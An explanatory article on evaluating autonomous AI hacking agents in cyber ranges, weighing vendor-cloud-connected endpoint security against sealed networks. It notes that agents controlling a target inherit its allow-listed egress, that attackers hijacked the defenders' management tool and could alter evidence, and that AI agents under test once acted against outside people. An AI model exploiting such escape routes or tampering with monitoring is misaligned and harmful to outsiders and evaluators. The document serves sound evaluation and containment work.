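# Vendor cloud access or a sealed network when testing AI agents against endpoint security

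## Why security software and sealed test networks conflict

A cyber range is a network of real or virtual machines built for practising or measuring computer attack and defence. Security staff have long trained on cyber ranges, and evaluators now also use them to find out how far an AI agent can carry an attack by itself. An AI agent here means the language model under test plus the software that lets it run commands and read the output. The evaluator gives the agent a goal, such as reaching a protected piece of data on one of the machines, and leaves it to work through the many steps in between. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the method in much the same way. AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests the most capable AI models.

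The early ranges had almost no defences. "The Last Ones", an AISI range that imitates a corporate network, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, became the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported that a later version had finished it in 6 of 10. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which gives the April results, notes that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the AI agent was not penalised for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and it expected undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the strongest models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of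 novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reports that AI agents solved hacking exercises in under an hour each, including harder ones that had defeated nearly all the people who tried them with the help of 2025 chatbots. It also concludes that useful tests will probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) does much of that detecting and countering on a company network. An EDR product installs a program called a sensor on each machine, which records activity and can block it. The product connects these sensors to central analysis and remote response tools. In the leading products, the central part is largely an online service that the vendor runs. This vendor cloud classifies files and behaviour, stores data and sends commands to the sensors. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush,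 2026) cites a combined enterprise market share of 57.7% for six leading vendors. It also describes a shift in the leading products from rules that the customer sets to automated components that the vendor manages and whose logic the customer cannot inspect. (Prinos and Brush both work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the automated attack tool in their experiment.) If they are right, an evaluator cannot imitate such a product by copying its rules and has to run the product itself, which companies run connected to its vendor.

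AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, illustrates this conflict. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in, and two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range ran automated endpoint protection, but no human or AI responded to incidents. It was also fully on-premises, with no outside cloud services. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that this is unusual today because most organisations rely on outside services, including cloud-based security tools. AISI kept the internet off throughout, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. That is a sound choice for safety, but it means the result cannot show how the same models would fare against endpoint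 protection connected to its vendor's cloud.

### Why containment falls to the network

Developers usually release their models with filters against misuse. One such filter, a cyber classifier, screens the model's inputs and outputs and blocks help with attacks. This interferes with capability tests, because a blocked answer reflects the filter rather than what the underlying model could have done. AISI, as a trusted testing partner of the developers, can disable the classifiers, and it did so when it tested the models on Zero Energy. The results show the most the models can do, which may be a good deal more than the public versions will do.

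The same decision removes a layer of protection during the test. The AI agent has instructions to attack, the skill to do so, and no filter between the model and the command line. Training may still restrain the model, but an evaluator can't be sure that it will. After an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents under test acted against outside people, AISI wrote that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Much of the protection then depends on the network, specifically which machines the agent can reach and whether anything it sends can leave the range.

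### The path of one suspicious file

Suppose the AI agent has gained a foothold on a Windows machine in the range. It writes a small program to collect passwords and saves it to disk. The file is new, so no catalogue of known malware contains it. The first part of what follows comes from Microsoft's documentation for its antivirus software, which works alongside its EDR product. Other vendors divide the work differently, but what matters here is the division between machine and cloud.

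The sensor first checks a file locally. It compares the file with patterns of common malware, runs small machine-learning models on it, and watches what the program does if it starts. Watching behaviour can also stop attacks that leave no file on the disk. Many files need no further checks because the local check gives a clear answer.

When the local software does not settle whether a file is malicious, the sensor sends a query to the vendor cloud. The query carries metadata about the file, but not the file itself: hashes (short fingerprints computed from the contents), the size, the signer, the process that created it, the network addresses involved and any changes to the system. Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight* describes the trigger as a file that is suspicious but that the local software has not detected as malware. Larger models in the cloud compare the metadata with signals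 from a vast number of other machines, and often return a verdict within milliseconds. Depending on the type of query, the file either stays closed until the verdict arrives or opens while the analysis continues. This difference matters a great deal in a test because a program that collects passwords may need only a moment to do so.

Sometimes the metadata is not enough to judge a suspicious file, and the cloud service requests the file itself. The sensor then uploads a copy, which is called sample submission. The vendor can scan the copy and detonate it, which means running it in an analysis machine to see what it does. Microsoft's own account, *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017), describes how this worked against the ransomware Bad Rabbit. The first customer's machine allowed the file to run, and eight more victims followed while Microsoft detonated the sample. A classifier then rated the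 file as malware with 90.7% confidence, enough to start blocking, and the tenth customer to download it was protected 14 minutes after the first encounter. Products have changed since, but detonation may still come too late for the first machine a new tool reaches and protect only the machines it reaches later. An AI agent that carries one program across a network could therefore get through the first machine and fail at the fourth, a result an evaluator might misread without knowing about this delay.

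In the last two steps, the central service raises an alert that links this event to others on the network, and a command may follow that cuts a machine off from its neighbours or restricts a user account. This can happen without a human. Prinos and Brush ran an automated attacker against Microsoft's product on a lab network of eight machines. In early trials, the vendor's automation restricted accounts, isolated machines and stopped the theft of credentials before the attacker's actions had produced any data, and several runs in a row yielded almost nothing. This was partly because alerts left over from earlier runs had raised the machines' risk ratings, which triggered the automation. The defence an attacker meets can therefore depend on history stored in the vendor cloud as well as on the attacker's current actions.

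Cutting the connection divides the path as follows, for a product whose console and response tools sit in the vendor cloud.

| Step | Where it happens | With the connection cut |
|---|---|---|
| Local check | On the machine | Continues, with the patterns and models of the last update |
| Query about the file | From sensor to vendor cloud | Stops |
| Cloud verdict | In the vendor cloud | Stops; only the local verdict remains |
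| Upload and detonation | In the vendor cloud | Stops |
| Alert | In the central console | Stops there; the machine may keep a local record |
| Remote response | Command from cloud to sensor | Stops; the sensor can still block locally |

A sealed sensor is therefore weaker, but it can still catch an AI agent that downloads a well-known password tool. It is mainly worse at detecting new files and activity that looks harmless on each machine alone, and how much worse depends on the product and the test. This is a problem for the evaluator because capable AI agents produce new files. Help Net Security reports that the models built or repaired their own tools on Zero Energy, and the cloud query exists to check newly written files like these.

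Sealing a test network can leave a security product unsupported as well as weaker. Microsoft's *Configure your network environment to ensure connectivity with Defender for Endpoint service* describes the company's EDR product as a cloud security solution and says it is not supported on machines that cannot connect to the cloud service either directly or through a proxy (an intermediate server that passes traffic on). An evaluator who completely seals off such a product is testing it in a configuration its maker does not support, so a poor result is weak evidence about how it performs in normal use.

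### What a sealed range is sealed from

The strictest arrangement is an air gap, in which the range has no network connection to outside systems. Looser arrangements permit some egress, which is traffic leaving the range. An evaluator can limit egress with an allow-list, a list of permitted destinations with everything else blocked. Selective egress, the arrangement at issue here, closes the range except to destinations on an allow-list, in this case the addresses of the vendor cloud.

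Tests of AI agents seldom meet the strict definition of an air gap. A leading model usually runs on its developer's servers or another remote computing cluster, because it needs special hardware and developers guard the model files closely. Each command the agent runs in the range comes from that remote model, which needs the result before it can produce the next command. On Zero Energy, with the internet off, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) at a cost of $168. Per-token billing suggests that the model was hosted remotely. If so, commands and results crossed the edge of the range throughout the run, and "internet off" meant that the machines inside could not open their own connections.

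This arrangement is not improper. The evaluator's software can restrict this channel to commands and their results, which makes it much narrower than a route to the internet. But the channel still limits secrecy, because whoever hosts the model also handles the text of every tool the model writes. A range can keep those tools from the security vendor while routinely passing them to the model's developer in the same run.

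AISI did the opposite in the exercise that led to its incident report. It used virtual machines to isolate the AI agents from the rest of its own infrastructure, but deliberately left the internet open so that the agents could download what they needed. It has since tightened internet access and added monitoring during tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Vendors also use these terms differently. In Microsoft's instructions, setting up devices "without Internet access" means giving them access through a proxy or another network device, which an evaluator would certainly count as a connection. So "sealed", "isolated" and "air-gapped" mean little unless the writer specifies what is separated from what, since the attacking machine, the targets, the sensors, the model and the evaluator's own systems may each have different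 connections.

The sensors are the difficult item on that list because they run on the machines that the AI agent is trying to take over. If selective egress relies on a simple firewall rule that lets a target machine contact the vendor cloud, the rule covers the whole machine, not just the sensor, so an agent that takes control of the machine gets the same access.

### Realism, containment and confidentiality

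The reason to connect a test network to the vendor's cloud is to make detection realistic. A sensor cut off from its vendor is a weaker defence than most companies use, so readers may overestimate an AI agent that defeats it. But a connected product can also be weak, and its behaviour can change. Prinos and Brush cite an assessment by Karantzas and Patsakis in which most of eleven commercial EDR products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks. In Prinos and Brush's own lab, the product's automated behaviour changed during the evaluation. A connection brings the test closer to ordinary conditions, but the product may then behave differently from one run to the next, which makes two models harder to compare.

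Containment, however, is a reason to keep the network sealed. Traffic from the range can reach every address on an allow-list, so the evaluator has to trust both the filter that enforces the list and the services at those addresses. With the misuse filters off, misplaced trust could harm outsiders who never agreed to take part in a test.

Even perfect containment of the AI agent does not keep its tools confidential, because the security sensor may send copies of them to the vendor as part of its normal operation. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) reports that, during an outbreak of the Emotet malware, the company's antivirus software sent it a copy of the file less than a minute after the first encounter. Under the default setting that Microsoft now documents, the software automatically uploads "safe" samples, meaning those unlikely to contain personal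 data. The examples given are programs, program libraries and scripts, which are the usual forms of an attack tool.

The harm an upload does is debatable. Microsoft treats samples as customer data and follows the customer's choices about where and how long to store them. A vendor that learns of a new technique can also protect people against it, which some evaluators may want. Others will have promised a model's developer or a government that they will limit access to such tools. An upload can also spoil later tests, because the product may recognise a tool that the vendor's classifiers have already processed.

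The three aims cannot be adjusted separately. An evaluator worried about uploads can turn off sample submission, but in Microsoft's product this also disables the feature that holds back a new file for cloud analysis, and leaves cloud detection to rely on metadata alone. The product still sends that metadata to the vendor, so the path out of the range stays open. Closing the path keeps the tools from reaching the vendor and removes one way out for the AI agent, but it also disables the cloud detection that the evaluator installed the product to test.

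## Deciding whether a test needs the vendor cloud

How much that loss matters depends on what the evaluator wants to learn from the cyber range. The evaluator may want to know whether the AI agent can complete the attack at all, whether a typical company would notice it, whether the company's defences would stop it in time, or whether the agent changes its approach after a block. These questions need different network setups, so an evaluator who chooses the question first may find that the test does not need the vendor connection.

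### What each question demands of the range

An evaluator needs no vendor cloud, and perhaps no security product, to test whether an AI agent can complete an attack. The Last Ones ran without defensive tools and still showed differences between models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access to them.

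A sealed range can also be much harder than The Last Ones. AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps and made it difficult through configuration. The range has three separate installations of Active Directory (Microsoft's system for managing the users and machines on a network), signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. None of this needs an outside connection, and the models' results still differed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, unlike the two newer models. Help Net Security also lists flaws that made the range easier than a real network. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly on the range's virtual machines, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. A vendor connection would have fixed neither problem,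 so for a test of bare capability, checking the range may be a better use of effort than connecting it to the vendor cloud.

It is harder to establish whether a typical company would notice the attack, because that takes a record of the activity, an alert and someone who reads the alert. A sealed network can supply the record, since evaluators can collect traffic records, security logs and data from intrusion-detection sensors without any vendor's cloud. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, used these sources to score 18 models against a defended Active Directory network, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The firm also found that Claude Sonnet 5, which ranked 15th with a score of 13, rivalled the leader's 80 once it had software that connected it to hacking tools and kept it on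 task. Different supporting software probably also leaves different traces, so a detection result applies to the model and that software together.

An attack can leave a trace in a log without anyone noticing it. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study by Yang and colleagues in which security staff received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, related to real attacks. A company relies on the product's central analysis to prioritize those few, and sealing the range usually cuts off that analysis. A test in a sealed range can therefore show that an attack was visible, but claiming that a typical company would have noticed it requires the connected product and a stated assumption about who reads the alerts and how quickly.

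The case for a connection is strongest when the test measures whether the defences would stop the attack in time, because a product that runs its response from the cloud can block only what its sensor can handle alone once it is sealed off. The time available varies widely between steps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and the median run took far longer. Even in five hours, a staffed security team could have intervened before the end if an early alert had reached it. But stealing a password may take seconds, and only an automated block is fast enough to prevent that.

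An evaluator can test whether an AI agent adapts when blocked without using a vendor's cloud. A local sensor, a firewall rule or a person playing the defender can block the agent, as can the self-hosted detection covered in the next section. The agent also needs a reason to avoid detection, which The Last Ones did not provide because it imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. The evaluator needs a vendor connection only to test how the agent copes with a particular product's response, such as disabling a user account halfway through the attack.

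### Calls for ranges with defenders

Evaluators have acknowledged that their ranges lack defenders. In Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI says that its evidence from May does not show how these capabilities will perform against defended company systems. When AISI released its Mythos Preview results in April, it noted the missing defences and announced plans to build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. It repeated the caveat in July. Zero Energy delivered part of the plan in December, but not the incident response. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber security authority, says the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

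AISI also describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do, which better supporting software, a larger budget or human help might increase. This is consistent with Haigh, who is describing a network where defenders respond to the attack and the same models might achieve less.

Writing for RAND, Sperisen and colleagues recommend that tests include active defenders, though they expect such tests to be much more complex and expensive to build, and the outcome to depend on the defenders' skill. They also point out that tests of attack alone leave out the help that AI may give to defenders.

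AISI and RAND want defenders who detect and respond, but they don't call for a vendor connection. A cloud-connected product that nobody monitors provides only part of what they want. A sealed range with a skilled human team may come closer to what RAND describes, although evaluators with different teams would struggle to compare their results.

### Detection rates with and without the connection

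The Austrian testing institute AV-Comparatives measures how much products depend on their clouds. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2025), it installed 19 consumer security products on fully updated Windows 11 machines and had each scan the same 9,995 malicious files, first offline and then online. The table shows the share of files each product detected before any file ran.

| Product | Offline | Online | Difference in points |
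|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 67.6% | 95.4% | 27.8 |
| Quick Heal | 75.6% | 93.2% | 17.6 |
| McAfee | 87.3% | 99.3% | 12.0 |
| Trend Micro | 85.9% | 96.1% | 10.2 |
| Microsoft | 88.4% | 97.9% | 9.5 |
| Kaspersky | 93.7% | 98.1% | 4.4 |
| Malwarebytes | 94.7% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| Avast, AVG, Norton | 97.4% | 98.9% | 1.5 |
| Avira, F-Secure, TotalAV | 97.9% | 98.9% | 1.0 |
| ESET | 98.0% | 98.3% | 0.3 |
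| Bitdefender, Total Defense, VIPRE | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0 |
| G Data | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0 |
| K7 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0 |
| Average of all 19 | 93.1% | 98.0% | 4.9 |

(For the last five products AV-Comparatives prints a single figure. The published averages come out right only if that figure counts as both the offline and the online rate.)

Products vary widely around the average. ESET's detection rate barely fell offline, while Panda went from missing about one file in 22 to missing almost one in three. Microsoft's product missed about 210 files with the connection and about 1,160 without it, more than five times as many. The 19 products give fewer than 19 independent results, because several share a detection engine and whole groups therefore have identical scores. Since products differ this much, the choice of product may matter as much as the choice of network, and a sealed range loses little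 of this kind of detection if the product relies little on its cloud. Some products have to work offline. In January 2026, AV-Comparatives ran its annual certification of products that protect industrial systems in fully offline, air-gapped environments.

Scanning is only part of what a sensor does. AV-Comparatives then ran every file that the scans had missed, with the cloud available, and counted a failure if the product neither prevented nor reversed the file's changes to the system. The products stopped 99.92% of the files on average, and Microsoft's stopped all of them. The institute did not repeat this stage offline, so it is unknown how many of Microsoft's 1,160 misses the sensor would have caught by watching the files run without the cloud. The offline scan rate is therefore a minimum for what a sealed sensor would stop in this set of files.

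A product may also flag more files when it works offline. AV-Comparatives warns that false alarms may rise because the product can no longer check files against the vendor's list of known harmless programs. It also says that a few products detect some threats only in offline scans. On a sealed range, a product might therefore block an ordinary administration tool that it would have allowed with the connection on. An evaluator who counts every block as a success would then overstate how well the product works offline.

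### Why scan results transfer poorly to intrusions

The rates in the table come from a test on malicious files, and an AI agent moving through a network behaves quite differently. AV-Comparatives chose recent, widespread malware, stopped collecting it at the beginning of August and tested at the beginning of September with the latest updates, so vendors had about a month to add those files to the patterns stored on each machine. They would have had no time to do this for a program that an AI agent wrote ten minutes earlier, so both rates are probably too high for such a program. The gap between the rates could also be wider, because the cloud query is meant for unfamiliar files, or narrower, if the cloud detects the new program no better than the sensor does.

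Many attacks also avoid leaving a file to scan. AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025 Consumer* (2025) describes scripts that install a backdoor without a file and open a control channel to a remote attacker. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026) reports that attacks increasingly rely on legitimate parts of the operating system, and that a product may detect them only when they start, in memory, or in their network traffic. A product's detection rate in file scans is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects attacks at those later points, and an attacker who logs in with a stolen password may not be detected at any of them.

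A scan also treats each file separately, whereas an intrusion is a sequence of steps, and detecting it early is more useful than detecting it late. AV-Comparatives' Endpoint Prevention and Response test takes into account which stage an attack reaches before the product detects and blocks it, according to the company's *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025 Enterprise* (2025). In that test's 2026 edition, 11 of 14 products passed, according to AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026). Its design suits an evaluator of AI agents much better than a file scan does, but a pass does not show how the product would have done without its cloud.

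The table covers consumer products, but company networks usually run something else. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) covers 16 business products, including ones from CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Elastic. Elastic detected all 1,000 malware samples in one part of that test. The headline results do not separate offline from online detection, so the consumer figures are still only a rough guide to how much products differ, and a poor estimate for any one EDR product.

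### An automated attacker against a connected product

Prinos and Brush tested something closer to a real intrusion. Their lab had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine in two linked Active Directory installations, so an attacker had to steal credentials in one part of the network to move into another. The attacks came from NodeZero, Horizon3.ai's automated penetration tester, which chains many steps without human help. The network was defended by Microsoft Defender XDR, which combines Microsoft's EDR product with its other security tools.

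The experiment compared two defenders, the general-purpose language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's small security model Foundation-Sec-8B. After each attack, the defending model received records from both sides and chose which of Microsoft's protective rules to switch on or off, within a budget that allowed two or three upgrades a round. NodeZero then attacked again. In each of four pairs of trials, both models started from the same baseline attack. NodeZero ran 20 attacks over nine days, 16 of them after a defending model had chosen its rules.

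The models' choices made little difference to the number of blocks. In six of the eight trials, the model chose the same three protections, two against credential theft and one against running commands remotely with common administration tools. The paper's counts for the 16 attacks add up to 4,758 blocks. The rules the models chose produced 51 of these, and Microsoft's automated response, which restricts user accounts, produced the other 4,707, or about 99%. Its share of a trial's blocks ranged from 28.6%, in a trial with only seven blocks, to 100%. The 99% is probably somewhat too high, because Microsoft's records list every block by the automated response but list a rule's blocks at most once an hour for each process.

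The team switched off cloud-delivered protection and sample submission because Microsoft changes its cloud detection continually and the team wanted one less thing to vary. Even without cloud verdicts on files, the vendor's automation made nearly all the blocks. "Cloud detection" therefore covers at least file verdicts and a central system that watches accounts and machines and orders a response, and an evaluator should treat the two separately. An evaluator can do without cloud file verdicts and still see most of this product's automated defence, but sealing the range would probably remove both. The experiment included no sealed runs, so the results don't show how much further an attacker would have got in one.

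One of three lessons Prinos and Brush draw is that commercial EDR records are made for security staff and can mislead researchers who use them as measurements. The rule against stealing credentials from memory fired 55 times while NodeZero made 370 attempts, but the team found that almost all the programs that triggered it were ordinary Windows and Azure processes, so 15% is not the rule's success rate against NodeZero. The rule against remote commands fired 47 times against 66 attempts. Many of those events did involve processes that NodeZero had started, but because of the hourly limit on reporting, the count doesn't show how often the rule worked. NodeZero's own records also showed 15 actions that something had prevented from running, two of which had no matching block in Microsoft's data. Although that number is small, it is a reason for evaluators to keep a record on the attacker's side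 too.

Another lesson is to attribute each block to the part of the product that made it. An evaluator who counted only the total would have credited the defending models with thousands of blocks that Microsoft's automation made. Evaluators can make the same mistake when the AI agent under test is the attacker. If they don't know which component stopped the agent, they can't tell whether a sensor on a sealed network would also have stopped it.

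The paper's figures also show a large gap between detection and prevention. In the baseline and final attacks, the team could match between 86% and 100% of the attack events to a detection by the product, but the product prevented between 0% and 15.4% of them. The team matched events by machine and time, so some detections may have coincided with an attack step without being caused by it. Even so, a test that reported only detection would have made this defence look far stronger than one that reported prevention.

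### How old alerts shut down new runs

The product's automated behaviour varied during the experiment, partly because alerts left over from the team's earlier attacks had made Microsoft's automated response step in early. Such alerts and open incidents are stored in the vendor cloud, so they remain when the evaluator resets the machines. An evaluator who saw only the nearly empty results might have concluded that the attacker was weak or the defence excellent, when the product was partly reacting to earlier attacks.

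To address this, the team closed old alerts and incidents between runs, released isolated machines and reset the risk ratings. Someone had to release restricted user accounts by hand in the web portal because Microsoft offered no API for it. The team introduced the full clean-up only after the first two pairs of trials. The baseline attacks for those pairs set off 991 and 111 account restrictions, while the later baselines set off 2 and 71.

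The product still behaved inconsistently after the clean-up. Prinos and Brush point to a ninefold rise in restrictions between two baseline attacks two days apart, with no change in the lab's configuration. Both attacks took place before the full clean-up, so leftover alerts may account for part of that rise. The fourth pair of trials, run after the clean-up, is stronger evidence. From the same baseline of 71 restrictions, one trial ended with 34 and the other with 924. The defending model had switched on no protections in the trial that ended with 924. An evaluator who tests two AI agents on different days could mistake variation like this for a difference between the agents. Alternating the two agents' runs and repeating them would reduce that risk.

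These findings come from one lab, one attacker and one product. Prinos and Brush leave open whether the findings hold for other vendors or for attackers built on language models. An AI agent that detects it has lost an account might respond quite differently from NodeZero, which is a commercial tool.

### Small differences over 32 steps

Even a modest loss of detection at each step can greatly raise an attacker's chance of finishing unseen. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack has 32 steps, the same number as The Last Ones, and that each step independently has the same chance *p* of being detected. The chance that the attacker finishes unseen is then (1 − *p*)³². If a connected sensor detects 8% of steps, this is 0.92³², or about 7%. If a sealed sensor detects 2%, it is 0.98³², or about 52%.

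The chance of detection per step also affects how early the defender notices an attack. At 8% per step, the defender is more likely than not to have seen something by the ninth step, with most of the attack still to come. At 2%, the chance of detection stays below one half even over the whole attack.

Real steps are not independent, however, most obviously because attackers repeat techniques. If a sensor fails to recognise a password tool on one machine, it will probably fail on the next nine too. Suppose the 32 steps consist of eight techniques, each used four times, and the sensor either recognises a technique every time or never does. The attacker then goes unseen 85% of the time if the sensor has a 2% chance of recognising each technique, and 51% of the time if it has an 8% chance. The connection still helps a good deal, but it no longer makes detection nearly certain.

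Central analysis can make detection more likely with each step of an attack because it links events across steps. A login at an odd hour, a new program and an unusual connection may each look harmless, yet together justify an alert. A sealed sensor loses this linking, among other things. How well products do it is uncertain. Prinos and Brush cite research by Shen and colleagues, which found that EDR products tend to split a long attack into single-step alerts whose confidence is too low for the products to act on.

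After the first alert, the steps become linked in other ways. A raised risk rating makes further blocks more likely, as it did in Prinos and Brush's lab, and a sample uploaded from one machine can change the verdict on the next. The blocks may also cluster around one account. In the lab, the automated response restricted essentially one user, whose account NodeZero had used as its first foothold, and not the administrator or other accounts it used. Steps through the first account tended to fail together, while steps through the others went ahead. An AI agent that understood why it was failing could switch accounts, and the chance of detection at the next step would then depend on whether it did.

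Some steps are also more conspicuous than others. If one of 32 steps raises an alarm 64% of the time and the rest never do, the average is still 2% per step, but the attacker goes unseen 36% of the time instead of 52%. An AI agent that finds a way around that one step goes unseen every time. An evaluator who wants to know how often an attack succeeds unseen should therefore count complete runs and record the steps at which the first alert and the first block occurred, since neither can be worked out from an average detection rate.

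## Getting realistic detection without a live connection

An evaluator can restore part of what the vendor cloud contributes while keeping the range sealed. The evaluator can run the detection server inside the range, perhaps with a private copy of the vendor's file verdicts and updates that staff carry in by hand, so that the defence can react to the AI agent during the run. The evaluator can also wait until the agent has finished, then analyse exported logs, or replay the attack against a connected product to see what the vendor cloud would have detected.

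### Detection servers inside the range

Customers can run the database and console of Elastic's security product on their own servers. The evaluator installs these in the range and puts a sensor on each machine. The sensor scans new files with a machine-learning model before they run, then watches running programs for ransomware, malicious code in memory and suspicious behaviour. By default, it blocks what it finds by quarantining the file or stopping the process. These checks run on the machine and should keep working without a connection, so the AI agent faces a defence that responds during the test.

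Sealing the range removes some of the product's features. Elastic offers its reputation service, which can flag a downloaded file for a low or malicious reputation, only to customers who use its cloud. The sensor also can no longer check with the cloud whether a file it is about to block is a known false alarm. Elastic warns that disabling its cloud services may weaken protection and produce more false alarms, which matches AV-Comparatives' warning about offline scans.

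A sensor in a sealed network may keep trying to reach its vendor. In *Unknown domain contacted in air-gapped environment*, a thread on Elastic's forum, a customer asks why a sealed network's firewall logged attempts to reach an unfamiliar Elastic address. An Elastic developer replies that the sensor sends file hashes there for the false-alarm check. The product now has a single setting that can disable every cloud service, including any that Elastic adds later. Using it reduces the sensor's entries in the firewall log, so a logged attempt to leave the range is more likely to come from the AI agent.

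Wazuh and Velociraptor are open-source alternatives. Wazuh collects logs from each machine and raises alerts when they match its rules. Velociraptor lets a defender search and control many machines from one server. Velociraptor's *Deployment Overview* says the server needs no outside database or cloud storage, and its *Self-Signed SSL* recommends a set-up for sites where internet access is unavailable or blocked. Velociraptor's detection rules run on each machine, which forwards only the matching events (Velociraptor, 2023). The tool also accepts rules written in Sigma, an open format that works across products, and Rapid7 (2023) shows how to apply them to both live activity and stored logs. These rules still work in a sealed range, but they don't update after the evaluator imports them.

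Prinos and Brush point out that both open-source tools follow rules and depend on an operator, and that neither has an automated response layer like those in commercial products. That layer did nearly all the blocking in their lab, so an evaluator who installs only the open-source tools needs a person or another AI system to respond instead.

The open-source tools mainly require staff time. Elastic's product can also require a paid licence, because the three protections that watch running programs are on by default only with its Platinum or Enterprise tiers, and remote response needs Enterprise. Elastic notes that a sealed installation also has to host its own copies of the services that supply updates.

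### AI defenders and the tools they use

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested AI attackers against AI defenders operating Wazuh and Velociraptor on two sealed ranges. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran both the attackers and the defenders. Every attacker used Claude Opus 4.6 and had instructions to imitate one of five state-linked hacking groups. Ten experiments used an enterprise network of about 20 machines, and ten used a military scenario with about 15 machines split between two organisations. Each defender had 30 minutes to prepare before an attack that lasted about five and a half hours.

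The paper, published in June, counts all ten enterprise experiments as compromises, with 2 to 12 machines lost in each. On the military network, it counts nine successful defences and one draw. Two of these results are borderline. In one enterprise experiment, the attacker took only two firewalls, although the paper's definition of a compromise requires control of the domain or at least three machines. In one military experiment, the attacker broke into two machines after the defender's session had ended.

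The difference in results between the two ranges is weak evidence about the defenders. In earlier work on the same ranges, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 4 hours to take the enterprise network and about 48 hours, over several sessions, to take the military one. So most attackers would probably have failed to take the military network in five and a half hours even if nobody had defended it. Balassone and colleagues attribute the military result to the network's layout, which confined attackers to the outer segments.

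An AI defender reacts to the attacker, but its quality varies. Defenders that used Opus 4.6 lost an average of 4.6 machines on the enterprise network, compared with 9.8 for those that used alias2-mini, a smaller model that Alias Robotics built to run on a customer's own hardware. A local model suits a sealed range because it needs no outside connection, but this one was the weaker defender in these five runs. In three of the ten enterprise experiments the defender never detected the attacker, and the fastest detection, after 8 minutes, came in the run with the most machines lost. Some defenders also harmed their own side. One left a password in readable form on a Windows machine, where the attacker found it, and another locked itself out.

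In most of the enterprise experiments, the attackers took over Velociraptor, the defenders' own management tool. (The figure is 8 of 10 in the abstract, but all of them in one passage of the results.) The range's security tools came with preset credentials, which the attackers used where the defender had not changed them. Velociraptor can run commands on every machine it manages, so the attackers could too, through a channel that looked like ordinary administration. Balassone and colleagues found that changing those credentials in advance helped more than any other defensive action.

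Self-hosting therefore removes the path to the outside but not the risk in the security software. According to Velociraptor's documentation, the tool is a "highly privileged service" that users need to secure, and they should install at least version 0.77.3 to fix several security flaws. The enterprise range ran version 0.6.7. The attackers did not need a software flaw, but old versions are easy to overlook in a sealed range because nothing there updates by itself.

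An AI agent that takes over the detection server in a properly sealed range still can't reach outsiders, but it can alter the evidence. The evaluator should therefore keep a separate record on a system that no machine in the range can control. The evaluator should also decide beforehand whether the server is a fair target. Real companies sometimes leave default passwords in place, and an agent that exploits one has shown a relevant skill. But if the password is only left over from building the range, the result may overstate what the agent could do elsewhere.

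### Private reputation services

A private reputation service would restore file reputation checks, one of the functions a self-hosted console lacks. The vendor supplies a server with a copy of its file verdicts, and the sensors query that server instead of the vendor cloud. The sensors could then immediately block the AI agent's files based on those verdicts, which would be only as recent as the last synchronisation. The evaluator would have to pay for the service, maintain another server, and find a way to update it without breaking the test network's isolation.

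A private server would help most with files that the vendor already knows. It could recognise a common password tool, and it could clear harmless programs, which should reduce false alarms. It would have no verdict on a program that the AI agent had just written, and it could not analyse the program as the vendor cloud does. Blocking every unknown file would stop such programs, but also ordinary scripts that administrators write.

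A vendor that offers a self-hosted console may not offer this service. Elastic offers only the console for self-hosting, and Microsoft does not support its EDR product on unconnected machines. An evaluator should ask the vendor to confirm in writing which functions work for the exact version in use, and whether the private server itself ever needs an outside connection.

### Updates carried in by hand

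A sensor without updates falls further behind each week. Elastic's *Configure offline endpoints and air-gapped environments* describes two ways to update sensors in a restricted network. A local server can forward each sensor's request to Elastic, but this leaves a live path to the outside. To keep the range sealed, staff can instead download the update files elsewhere and copy them to a file server in the range. Elastic advises sealed sites to update at least monthly, whereas a connected sensor checks for new files every hour by default.

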